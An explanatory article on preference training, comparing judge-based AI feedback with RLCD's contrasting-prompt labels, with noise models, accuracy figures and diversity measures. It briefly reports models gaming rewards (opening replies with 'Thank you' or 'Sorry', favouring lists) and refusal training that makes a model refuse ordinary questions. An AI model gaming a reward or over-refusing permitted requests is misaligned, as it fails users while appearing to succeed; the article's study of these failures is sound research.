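# Generating preference labels from contrasting prompts, and how feedback on a single aspect limits diversity

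## Preference training, AI feedback and diversity

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using pairs of responses, each labelled to show which response is better. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text, and usually also a round of fine-tuning on example answers. At first people supplied the labels, but since 2022 developers have increasingly used models to supply them. In one such method, developers prompt a model twice, once towards a quality such as harmlessness and once against it, and label the first response as the better one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) named this method Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation.

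Models that have been through these later stages of training tend to give less varied responses than the pretrained models they started from (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). It is harder to determine how much of that loss comes from the preference labels, and in particular from labels about a single quality.

### Preference pairs and reward models

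A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The person giving feedback preferred the second answer.

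The label does not record why the person preferred one response, which may have been for the correct name, the fuller sentence or the caution about dates. Developers who want more control ask for a comparison on one stated quality, or aspect, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or relevance. A response can easily be better on one aspect and worse on another.

Labels cover only the pairs somebody has compared, while training needs a score for any response the model might write. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a pretrained language model whose final output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, r. The standard assumption linking these numbers to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response a beats response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

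P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A pair in which the preferred response scores two points higher adds 0.13 to the sum (with natural logarithms). If it scores two points lower, the pair adds 2.13, so the pairs that the scores rank wrongly have the most influence on the fit. Liu and colleagues point out that this method can learn only differences in score, because adding ten points to every response's score doesn't change the sum.

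This formula treats a mislabelled pair the same as a correct one, so the mislabelled pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Label noise means both the share of pairs in which the worse response is marked as better and the pattern of those errors. The pattern matters because scattered errors partly cancel out over many pairs, while errors that all go in the same direction teach the reward model a false rule.

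### From scores to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards responses that score well. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. Developers almost always subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight.

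*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that drifts far from that text can get high scores for bad responses. Second, without the penalty, the language model could put nearly all its probability on one high-scoring answer. Standard preference training therefore already included a way to protect variety before anyone tried contrasting prompts.

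The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. A formula links the best possible model under the penalised objective to the rewards that produced it. Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula round, so that the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward, and substituted the result into Bradley–Terry. For a prompt x with preferred response a and rejected response b, the loss is

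−log σ( β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

where π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen starting model. Each bracket measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the outset both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b: the loss falls to 0.626. What lowers it is a widening gap between the two responses relative to the starting model. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. That helps when the labels are right. When a label is wrong and the model's own ordering was right, the mistaken pair is the one that gets the extra weight.

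### Two substitutes for human labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a label from a leading model at less than a cent. Yang and colleagues used roughly 40,000 prompts for each of their tasks. At that scale, human labels would cost at least $40,000 and possibly more than $400,000, compared with under $400 for labels from a model. Developers who use human labels also need detailed instructions for the labellers, often a firm to manage them, and new comparisons as the model changes, because labels work best on responses like those the current model writes. They may have to collect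 the labels again if they change the goal of training.

The first substitute is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which Bai and colleagues introduced to train a harmless assistant. In the form that matters here it trains on judge labels, meaning labels from a model that reads both responses and picks one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The assistant model writes two responses to the same prompt.
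2. A second model, the judge, receives the conversation, a written principle such as a request to choose the less harmful response, and the two responses marked (A) and (B).
3. The developers read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token, and rescale them to sum to one. A result of 0.8 to 0.2 becomes a soft label, which carries the judge's confidence as well as its choice.
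4. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and kept human labels for helpfulness. The order of the responses can affect a judge's choice, especially if the judge is a small model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They used a large judge to train a much smaller model, and human evaluators rated 88% of this RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for a model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. On summarisation, the two kinds of label worked about equally well.

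Judge labels can work very well. Their weak point is the first step, generating the responses, because two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good and give a judge little to distinguish. Even with human evaluators, Lee and colleagues found so many responses equally safe that they stopped ranking them for harmlessness and had people rate each one separately. In an example from Yang and colleagues, both responses go along with a user who wants to defame someone, and the judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, prefers one by 0.577 to 0.422. That preference was more decisive than about 60% of the judge's comparisons.

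Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This applies to competent judges, and a small model guessing between two near-identical responses can give labels that are noisy as well as biased.

Context distillation, the other substitute, uses no comparisons. A model behaves better when given a good instruction, and context distillation trains it to behave that way without the instruction. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They then fine-tuned the model so that its word probabilities without the prompt came as close as possible to the original model's probabilities with it.

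Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations themselves would have had a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns only that such lists are common. Distillation preserves the effect of the prompt, though contractors preferred the model that still had its prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. Later versions, including the one Yang and colleagues compared with RLCD, simply sample responses under the better prompt and fine-tune on them.

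Context distillation gives the model examples to copy but no worse responses to compare them with, so the model gets no information about what to avoid or which features made a good example good. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds that the method cannot, in theory, outperform the original model with its prompt, and that it may reduce the diversity of the model's responses. Bai and colleagues dropped context distillation from their pipeline because reinforcement learning improved their models much more.

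The method is still in use, though. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses it to train a cheap grading model. The grader is given an expert's comments, writes its own assessment, and then learns to produce such assessments without the comments. This worked as well as fine-tuning on the same quantity of the expert's full gradings. Lambert's textbook also describes a newer, related method called on-policy self-distillation. The model first writes a response without help, then scores each word of it after being given a hint. Training makes the words that score lower with the hint less likely. This restores some of the negative signal, so the objection that the model has no worse examples to learn from applies to the plain form of the method.

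RLCD takes the pair from RLAIF and the altered prompt from context distillation.

### What diversity means and how to measure it

Data diversity is how varied the responses in the training pairs are, and output diversity is how varied the trained model's responses are. Neither determines the other. A data set might hold ten thousand differently worded refusals, each preferred to a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning could still train the model to give only the refusal that the reward model scores highest. Conversely, brief training on a monotonous data set with a heavy KL penalty might leave the model's responses about as varied as before.

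Output diversity also depends on which responses are compared. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 responses to each prompt and compare them with one another, which measures variety within a prompt. Comparing responses to many different prompts instead measures variety across prompts. A model that always gives the same soup recipe and the same directions to the airport has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. That may be harmless unless the user wanted several ideas to choose from. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has lost both kinds of variety. A large loss of diversity, in which a few kinds of response take most of the probability, is usually called collapse.

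The oldest common measure of diversity counts distinct words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) wanted to know how often their chatbots fell back on "I don't know". In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, they divided the number of distinct words, and of distinct two-word sequences, by the total number of words generated. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) gives the simpler definition now in use, in which Dist-n is the percentage of n-word sequences in a text that are distinct. Dist-n falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so comparisons need equal amounts of text. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 words for each method, with at most 20 words from any one response.

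Two invented sets of refusals show what the measure picks up.

| Set | Responses | Dist-1 | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I cannot help with that. / I cannot help with this. / I cannot help with it. | 47% | 50% |
| B | I cannot help with that. / Sorry, my answer is no. / This request must be declined. | 100% | 100% |

Each set has 15 words and 12 two-word sequences, counted within responses. Set A has only 7 distinct words and 6 distinct sequences, so Dist-n correctly flags it as repetitive. Set B gets a perfect score, even though all three responses mean the same thing. Dist-n can also underrate differences in meaning. "Take the left road" and "take the right road" share most of their words but send the traveller in different directions. Li and colleagues had already noticed that wording can vary without the meaning changing. One technique they tried produced "I haven't a clue" alongside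 "I don't know".

Measures based on meaning are intended to close this gap. One common approach uses a separate model to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together, and then takes the average distance between the vectors. Karouzos and colleagues call this score SBERT, after the vector model. A score of 0 means that all the responses have the same vector. They also use the vectors to compute the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct responses in a sample and ranges from 1 to 16 for 16 responses. In addition, they use a classifier that checks whether one response contradicts or follows from another.

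Different measures of diversity can give opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an openly released model family, through its later training stages. On a story-writing task, variety of wording (measured by a relative of Dist-n that corrects for length) rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model. But the stories became more alike in meaning, with the SBERT score falling from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6. The meaning-based measures did not fully agree, since the classifier still labeled the stories' claims as logically distinct.

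Yang and colleagues reported only Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 as measures of diversity. These scores can show whether RLCD made the wording more repetitive, but they might not detect a narrowing of meaning like the one in Olmo 3.

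## How two contrasting prompts produce a labelled pair

RLCD uses contrasting prompts to make two responses differ, instead of relying on a judge to find a difference as RLAIF does. The training after labelling is ordinary preference training, so a team that already runs RLAIF has little to build apart from the prompts.

### The procedure

Yang and colleagues start with a pretrained model, a set of conversations and a stock of opposed descriptions, such as "(ethical and moral response)" and "(unethical and immoral response)". The method then runs as follows:

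1. Take a conversation in which it is the assistant's turn to reply.
2. Pick a pair of descriptions. Write one into the conversation to make the positive prompt, and the other to make the negative prompt.
3. Sample one response from each prompt, using the same model for both.
4. Label the response from the positive prompt as preferred. Nobody compares the two responses first, and the label is a plain 1 or 0 where a judge would give a probability.
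5. Train a reward model on the pairs.
6. Run PPO on the language model, with the reward model's scores and a KL penalty.

Yang and colleagues generated the pairs with pretrained models from Meta's LLaMA family, using the 7-billion-parameter model in one version of the experiment and the 30-billion-parameter model in another. In both versions, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Pretrained models aren't trained to stop at the end of a response, and LLaMA often continued into the user's next message, so they cut the text at that point. If a response had no recognisable end, they sampled again up to five times, and skipped the conversation if every attempt failed.

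For harmlessness and helpfulness, Yang and colleagues tried between 20 and 80 PPO steps, each using 512 responses, and six KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.032. They kept the combination with the highest average score from RLCD's own reward model. Selecting settings this way avoids relying on a stronger model or human labels, but if the reward model has learned a false rule, the selection will favour runs that exploit it.

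### A worked example

The conversation about defamation, in which a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred one bad response to another, shows what RLCD does differently. The user asks how to ruin someone's reputation. The assistant suggests a forged document, and when the user asks for more, it suggests false rumours. Finally, the user says they want to make a particular ugly accusation.

Each assistant turn in the text begins with the label "Assistant:". Suppose the random draw gives the pair about ethical and unethical responses. In the positive prompt, the last label becomes "Assistant (ethical and moral response):", and the model continues from there. The labels on the two earlier turns become "Assistant (unethical and immoral response):". The negative prompt swaps the two descriptions.

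LLaMA-7B responded to the positive prompt for this conversation by saying that the accusation was a bad idea, was probably false and could seriously damage the person's life. It responded to the negative prompt with "By all means, please do", and added that the internet never forgets. The first response isn't especially good, since it ends with a warning about what might come out in court, but it only has to be better than the second.

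Yang and colleagues put the opposite description on the earlier turns to increase the contrast. This probably works because a pretrained model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so two turns of bad advice make a third more likely. In the positive prompt, the unethical label on those turns signals that the final reply, labelled ethical, should be different. In the negative prompt, the forged document is labelled ethical, which suggests that an unethical reply should be even worse. Reversing the descriptions makes less sense when the assistant has behaved well so far, because the positive prompt then describes decent replies as unethical.

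### Two rules for writing the prompts

The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce responses with the desired quality. Otherwise, the two prompts should be as similar as possible, including in their wording. In Yang and colleagues' simplest example, a user complains that Joe is annoying, and the prompts differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". One response suggests that Joe might be having a bad day, and the other uses swear words about him.

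The need for similar wording follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a pair contains one response from each prompt, and write P₊ and P₋ for a response's probability under the positive and negative prompts. The odds that a, and not b, came from the positive prompt are P₊(a)P₋(b) to P₊(b)P₋(a). A reward model that fitted unlimited pairs perfectly would therefore give each response the score

r(a) = log P₊(a) − log P₋(a)

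plus a constant. Anything that the positive prompt makes more common raises the score, whether or not it has to do with the aspect. Suppose that a carelessly worded positive prompt leads to a numbered list in 20% of responses, and the negative prompt in only 5%. Among the pairs where exactly one response is a list, the list is the preferred response 83% of the time. The reward model will learn that lists are harmless, and reinforcement learning will produce more lists.

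Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, observed this kind of failure in safety training, although the responses in their pairs came from different models, not different prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the trained models remained easy to jailbreak (trick into harmful answers). A simple linear classifier could tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned differences in style instead of safety. RLCD avoids the most obvious version of this problem because one model writes both responses, but mismatched prompts could still cause a similar failure.

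Yang and colleagues advise putting more effort into matching the wording of the two prompts than into strengthening the contrast between them. In their experience, a short description in brackets provides enough contrast, because training amplifies even a small difference.

### The phrase pairs

The three tasks used 20 pairs in total: 16 for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. The table gives a selection.

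| Aspect | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | (harmless, helpful response) | (harmful, unhelpful response) |
| Harmlessness | (thoughtful response) | (thoughtless response) |
| Harmlessness | (simulating a very kind person) | (simulating a really evil person) |
| Helpfulness | (giving a helpful response) | (giving an unhelpful response) |
| Outline: interest | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns | Here is a very generic outline |
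| Outline: form | Here is a possible outline | Sure. The story starts with |
| Outline: relevance | Here is a possible outline | An apology for the difficult premise, then an outline "on a slightly different topic" |

The harmlessness prompt pairs correspond to the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues wrote for their judge, and RLCD draws one pair at random for each conversation. Three of the 16 pairs also cover helpfulness, as do some of the principles, so the "harmlessness" labels cover slightly more than one aspect. When Yang and colleagues tried a stricter set of four pairs that mentioned only harm, toxicity, ethics and offence, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation.

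The outline prompts supply the opening words of the response instead of describing it, and the model carries on as though it had already written them. Their wording also varies much more than that of the bracketed phrases. Yang and colleagues accept this variation because every outline prompt ends with "1.", so each response begins as the first item of a numbered list.

The bracketed phrases are shorter than the judge's principles and leave out many of their references to politeness. Yang and colleagues removed these references after early experiments in which the model quickly learned to begin most of its responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to raise the reward. They concede that such openings make a response more harmless in a trivial sense, and say they dropped the wording to make the comparison with RLAIF fairer.

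Matching the wording of the prompts would not have prevented this. "Polite" and "impolite" are as close in form as "harmless" and "harmful", and the prompts asked for politeness. The model can easily signal politeness with a word or two at the start of the response, which separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Someone had to read the outputs, notice the habit and edit the prompts by hand. Yang and colleagues suggest that a method for adjusting the strength of individual hints could replace such editing, but they did not try one.

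### What the bracketed phrases require of the model

LLaMA had no training in following instructions, but RLCD doesn't require any. The model only has to predict what kind of text usually follows a given description, which it can learn from plays, transcripts and forum posts.

Even so, the model sometimes fails to follow the prompt. In one of Yang and colleagues' randomly chosen examples, a user wants help vandalising a mailbox. LLaMA-7B agreed to help under both prompts, and its "good" response was a list of nonsensical steps. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the positive prompt produced an evasive answer that began by offering help, while the negative prompt produced a rebuke telling the user that they didn't know right from wrong. RLCD still labels the evasive answer as preferred. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* attributes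 such errors to the model's limited understanding of instructions and random sampling.

### Instructions in place of brackets

Later chat models are trained to follow instructions, including those in a system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Researchers can therefore tell the model directly what to write. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of principles to follow and principles to avoid. The Qwen2 developers instructed models to write responses that kept to these guidelines or departed from them, and used the responses for both fine-tuning and preference training. This only works if the model will break a rule on request, which safety training discourages.

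In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether preference training can change the stances a model takes on contested topics. Two popular preference datasets were of little use for this, because their preferred and rejected responses mostly differed in style and seldom in stance. So they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large chat model, answer each of 9,453 prompts twice, once as a strong supporter of some value and once as a strong opponent. The prompts covered 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

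The two system prompts differed only in using "support" or "opposition", so they followed the rule about wording almost perfectly. The responses could still differ in form. When asked what people can do to fight climate change, the supporter listed strategies, while the opponent questioned the premise and warned of job losses. The opponent couldn't answer directly because the question assumed that people should fight climate change.

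Because neither stance counts as better, Bhatia and colleagues could mark the supporting responses as preferred in one experiment and the opposing responses in another, using the same text both times. In RLCD, by contrast, reversing the labels would train a harmful model.

This method requires a model that will argue either side without refusing or softening its answer. One of the 11 topics was racism, so some prompts asked the model to support racism. Bhatia and colleagues chose their model because it had rarely refused in early trials, and they stated in the system prompt that the responses were for education and research. They read 100 of the pairs and found that the responses consistently took the assigned side.

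*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) extends reversible labels by keeping the system prompts in the training data. The method starts with a scoring guide and two target scores, and turns each score into a short system prompt. A model writes a response under each prompt, and each response is the preferred one under its own prompt. The trained model learns to switch its preference when the system prompt changes. The method works only if the model that writes the pairs can aim for a given score, including a low one.

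### Prompting only one side

A developer can also leave out the negative prompt and use the model's ordinary response as the worse one. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this to give small chat models one of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received about ten first-person statements describing the persona and wrote the preferred responses in character. The small model wrote the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without any persona instructions.

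This means the developer doesn't have to ask for bad behaviour, but the label is right only if the ordinary response lacks the trait. That is very likely for sarcasm but less likely for a persona such as "loving", since chat models are often warm already. The two responses also come from different models, so the small model may learn the larger one's style along with the persona.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used a single model to generate both responses. They were training a small chat model with 1.9 billion parameters, built for the video platform Bilibili, to refuse unsafe requests. The preferred response was the refusal the model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse, and the rejected response was its output without that instruction.

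Li and colleagues had first considered using refusals written by people. In their example, a user asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal explains what viruses do, says that spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned them low probability. Training towards them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Li and colleagues report that the model's own refusals did not have these side effects, but they give no figures for the comparison.

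One explanation is that a stock apology differs from the model's normal writing in many ways besides the decision to refuse, and training pushes the model towards all of them. A refusal in the model's own words leaves fewer differences to learn. The rule about matching the wording rests on the same reasoning, which here applies to the responses themselves.

The Index method needs a model that can already refuse sensibly when told to, which is a modest requirement even at this size. The requirement on the prompts is stricter. They must all be unsafe requests, because the system prompt will produce a refusal to any request, including harmless ones, and the refusal always gets the preferred label. Any ordinary question that slips into the set therefore trains the model to refuse ordinary questions.

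## Why prompt labels can be less noisy than a judge's

A prompt label depends only on which prompt produced which response, yet it can be right more often than the label of a judge that reads the text. Yang and colleagues explain how with a small statistical model, which also shows how far apart the two prompts have to push the responses and what the method gives up in exchange.

### The noise model

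The model represents each response's true quality on an aspect such as harmlessness as a number. The qualities of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The correct label names the response with the higher quality. A judge's estimate of each quality includes a random error, also normally distributed, and the judge picks the response with the higher estimate. Yang and colleagues give the errors a standard deviation of 1 too, because the same LLaMA model writes the responses and judges them.

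In RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt. Their true qualities differ by D, and the judge's errors on them differ by E. The judge picks the wrong response when E has the opposite sign to D and is larger in magnitude. D and E are independent and have the same spread, so if we plot each pair as a point, with D on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical, the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The wrong verdicts fill two 45-degree wedges, one for positive D and one for negative D. These cover 90 of the 360 degrees, so the judge is right 75% of the time.

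If the spreads differ, the wedges become wider or narrower, and the judge's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(σ_quality / σ_error) / π

This approaches 1 as the errors shrink. As they grow, it approaches 1/2, the accuracy of a coin toss.

Prompt labels involve no judge and so no E. What matters is Δ, the gap between the mean quality of responses to the positive prompt and the mean quality of responses to the negative prompt. If one response comes from each prompt, the difference in their qualities is normal with mean Δ and standard deviation √2. The label is right whenever this difference is above zero, which has probability

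Φ(Δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This equals the judge's 75% when Δ is about 0.95. At that gap, the average response to the positive prompt is better than about 83% of the responses to the negative prompt.

### Close pairs

A method could score well overall by labeling the obvious pairs correctly and doing no better than chance on the rest. Yang and colleagues therefore simulated 100 million pairs and looked separately at those whose qualities differed by at most 0.2. The judge was right on 52.8% of these close pairs, and prompt labels with a gap of 3 on 57.4%. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

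| Label | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, close pairs | Share of pairs that are close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one prompt | 0.75 | 0.528 | 11.2% |
| Prompt label, Δ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 11.2% |
| Prompt label, Δ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.525 | 8.8% |
| Prompt label, Δ = 3 | 0.98 | 0.574 | 1.2% |

To see why prompt labels can do better even here, take a pair whose qualities differ by x. Either the positive prompt produced the better response, and the difference is +x, or the negative prompt did, and it is −x. The differences form a bell curve centred on Δ, so +x is more likely than −x. Dividing the height of the curve at +x by its height at −x gives the odds that the label is right:

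exp(−(x − Δ)²/4) / exp(−(x + Δ)²/4) = e^(Δx)

For a typical close pair, x is about 0.1. With a gap of 3, the odds that the prompt label is correct are e^0.3, or 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57.4%. The judge has only the two texts, and its errors are far larger than the difference it has to detect. The prompt label adds information from outside the texts. It needs a gap of about 1.13 to beat the judge on close pairs, slightly more than the 0.95 or so it needs on pairs in general.

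The odds e^(Δx) also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each response's score equal to Δ times its quality. If all the assumptions held, a reward model trained on unlimited prompt labels would therefore rank every response correctly, even if Δ were small and nearly half the labels were wrong. Label noise would only increase the number of pairs needed.

### What a large gap costs

Real data sets are limited in size, so a large gap leaves few close pairs in them. Of 40,000 pairs, about 4,500 would be close if both responses came from a single prompt, but only about 480 would be with a gap of 3. A reward model can get most of the other pairs right by using a crude feature such as the presence of swear words. This prepares it poorly for reinforcement learning, where the language model's responses improve and the reward model has to choose between similar ones. Contrasting prompts also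 make the training responses unlike those the language model will write later, a separate problem that *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) formalises.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. They trained reward models on prompt labels, on labels from a large judge (LLaMA-3.3-70B), and on a mixture, then compared the reward models' choices with human labels. The mixture started with contrasting pairs, moved on to pairs combining a prompted response with an ordinary one, and ended with pairs of ordinary responses labelled by the judge. The table shows the reward models' accuracy.

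| Reward model | Aspect | Prompt labels | Judge labels | Mixture, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The mixture did best every time, although every method used the same number of pairs. Training order also mattered. For harmlessness at 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o preferred the final model to its starting model in 93% of comparisons when training went from easy pairs to hard ones, and in 80% when the order was reversed, compared with 85% for prompt labels alone. Hard pairs seem to help a reward model that has already learned from easy ones.

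Close pairs may also be worth including only if someone can label them well. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) generated both responses in a pair from the same prompt and had a preference model label them. When they sampled two responses to each prompt and labelled every pair, the resulting reward model's accuracy on summaries fell slightly, from 70.9% to 70.2%. When they sampled 64 and paired the best with the worst, it rose to 72.5%. Earlier research on human labels, by contrast, had found that removing the pairs people were unsure about made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs can still be useful when humans label them, because a human label is a better guide to human preferences than a model's guess.

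Yang and colleagues expect both the quality of responses and the judge's errors to vary less as models grow, so the same two prompts would produce a larger gap relative to that variation. They suggest using weaker prompts to compensate. They also suggest that if a developer has a judge that can label close pairs accurately, it may be better to make the two responses closer together.

### The measured accuracy of the labels

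To check the labels, Yang and colleagues trained a separate LLaMA-7B reward model on human preferences and counted how often each method's labels agreed with it. The last column below gives the gap that would produce the prompt labels' accuracy under the noise model, calculated as √2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

| Aspect | Model writing the pairs | Judge labels | Prompt labels | Implied Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
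| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Prompt labels were more accurate than the judge's in every row, even though every implied gap is below the 0.95 needed to match the noise model's 75%-accurate judge. Taken at face value, these results mean that the prompt labels did better because the real judges were much less accurate than 75%, and that the prompts had only a modest effect.

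These gaps are rough estimates, because the reward model used for checking makes mistakes too. Suppose it is right with probability y, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those in the labels. If the labels' true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy m will satisfy

m − 1/2 = (2y − 1)(a − 1/2)

An imperfect checker therefore moves every measured accuracy towards 50%. The preference models that Pace and colleagues trained on the same family of human data agreed with held-out human labels 71.4% of the time on harmlessness and 66.9% on helpfulness, so 0.714 is a plausible y for harmlessness. With that value, the measured accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.73, and the implied gap rises from 0.36 to 0.88.

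The same correction does not work for helpfulness. With a checker that is right 66.9% of the time, measured accuracy could not exceed 0.669 even if all the labels were correct, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.68 and 0.74. This may be because pairs from contrasting prompts are easier to check than the pairs people labelled, or because the checker and the prompt labels share some mistakes, for instance by both favouring longer responses. The human labels also contain errors, and the people who wrote them followed instructions that differed slightly from RLCD's prompts.

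In other tests, the result depended heavily on the checker. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used prompts in the style of RLCD with a 34-billion-parameter chat model, and had two models check a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 75.5% of the labels, which implies a gap of 0.98. PairRM, a small reward model, agreed with only 56.5%, which implies a gap of 0.23. PairRM is probably the less accurate checker. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and it got 65.5% right. If 71% of the labels were correct, a checker with that accuracy would agree with 56.5% of them, so the two results may be closer than they look.

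Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the model to think about what makes a response good or bad before writing one. The two checkers then agreed with 91.5% and 85.5% of the labels, which implies gaps of 1.9 and 1.5. Better prompts can evidently widen the gap a lot.

Better models can also widen the gap between the positive and negative prompts. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o compare prompted responses with ordinary ones. On harmlessness, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did worse with the positive prompt than without it in 12.4% of pairs, and better with the negative prompt than without it in 11.4%. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. Counting ties as half right and adding the gaps on either side of the ordinary response gives a total gap of about 2.6 for Gemma, 4.0 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 and 5.7 for Qwen2.5. These are much larger than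 the gaps for the original LLaMA models, although some of the difference may come from using GPT-4o as the checker.

With a gap of 4, almost every prompt label would be correct. But the reward model that Lin and colleagues trained on LLaMA-3's prompt labels agreed with human labels on only 65% of harmlessness pairs. At that gap, the shortage of hard examples, or some other difference between the training and test pairs, matters far more than label noise.

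### Where the assumptions fail

Yang and colleagues suspect that a small judge's errors vary more than the quality of the responses does, because the judge has to process a longer text containing both responses. The measured accuracies support this. Under the formula for the judge's accuracy, 66% accuracy on helpfulness at 30 billion parameters means that the errors vary 1.8 times as much as quality does, and 56% at 7 billion means that they vary 5.2 times as much.

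The model also assumes that quality varies equally under both prompts. If it doesn't, the reward model can learn to score responses incorrectly even from unlimited data. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1 under the positive prompt and 1.5 under the negative prompt, and that the positive prompt's average is higher by 1. Exceptionally good responses then come disproportionately from the negative prompt, because its responses vary more. The ideal score, log P₊ − log P₋, peaks at 0.8 above the positive prompt's average quality and falls after that, so the reward model would penalise the very best responses. Real distributions may not have such regular tails, but the example shows that a correct average difference isn't enough for the reward model to rank responses correctly.

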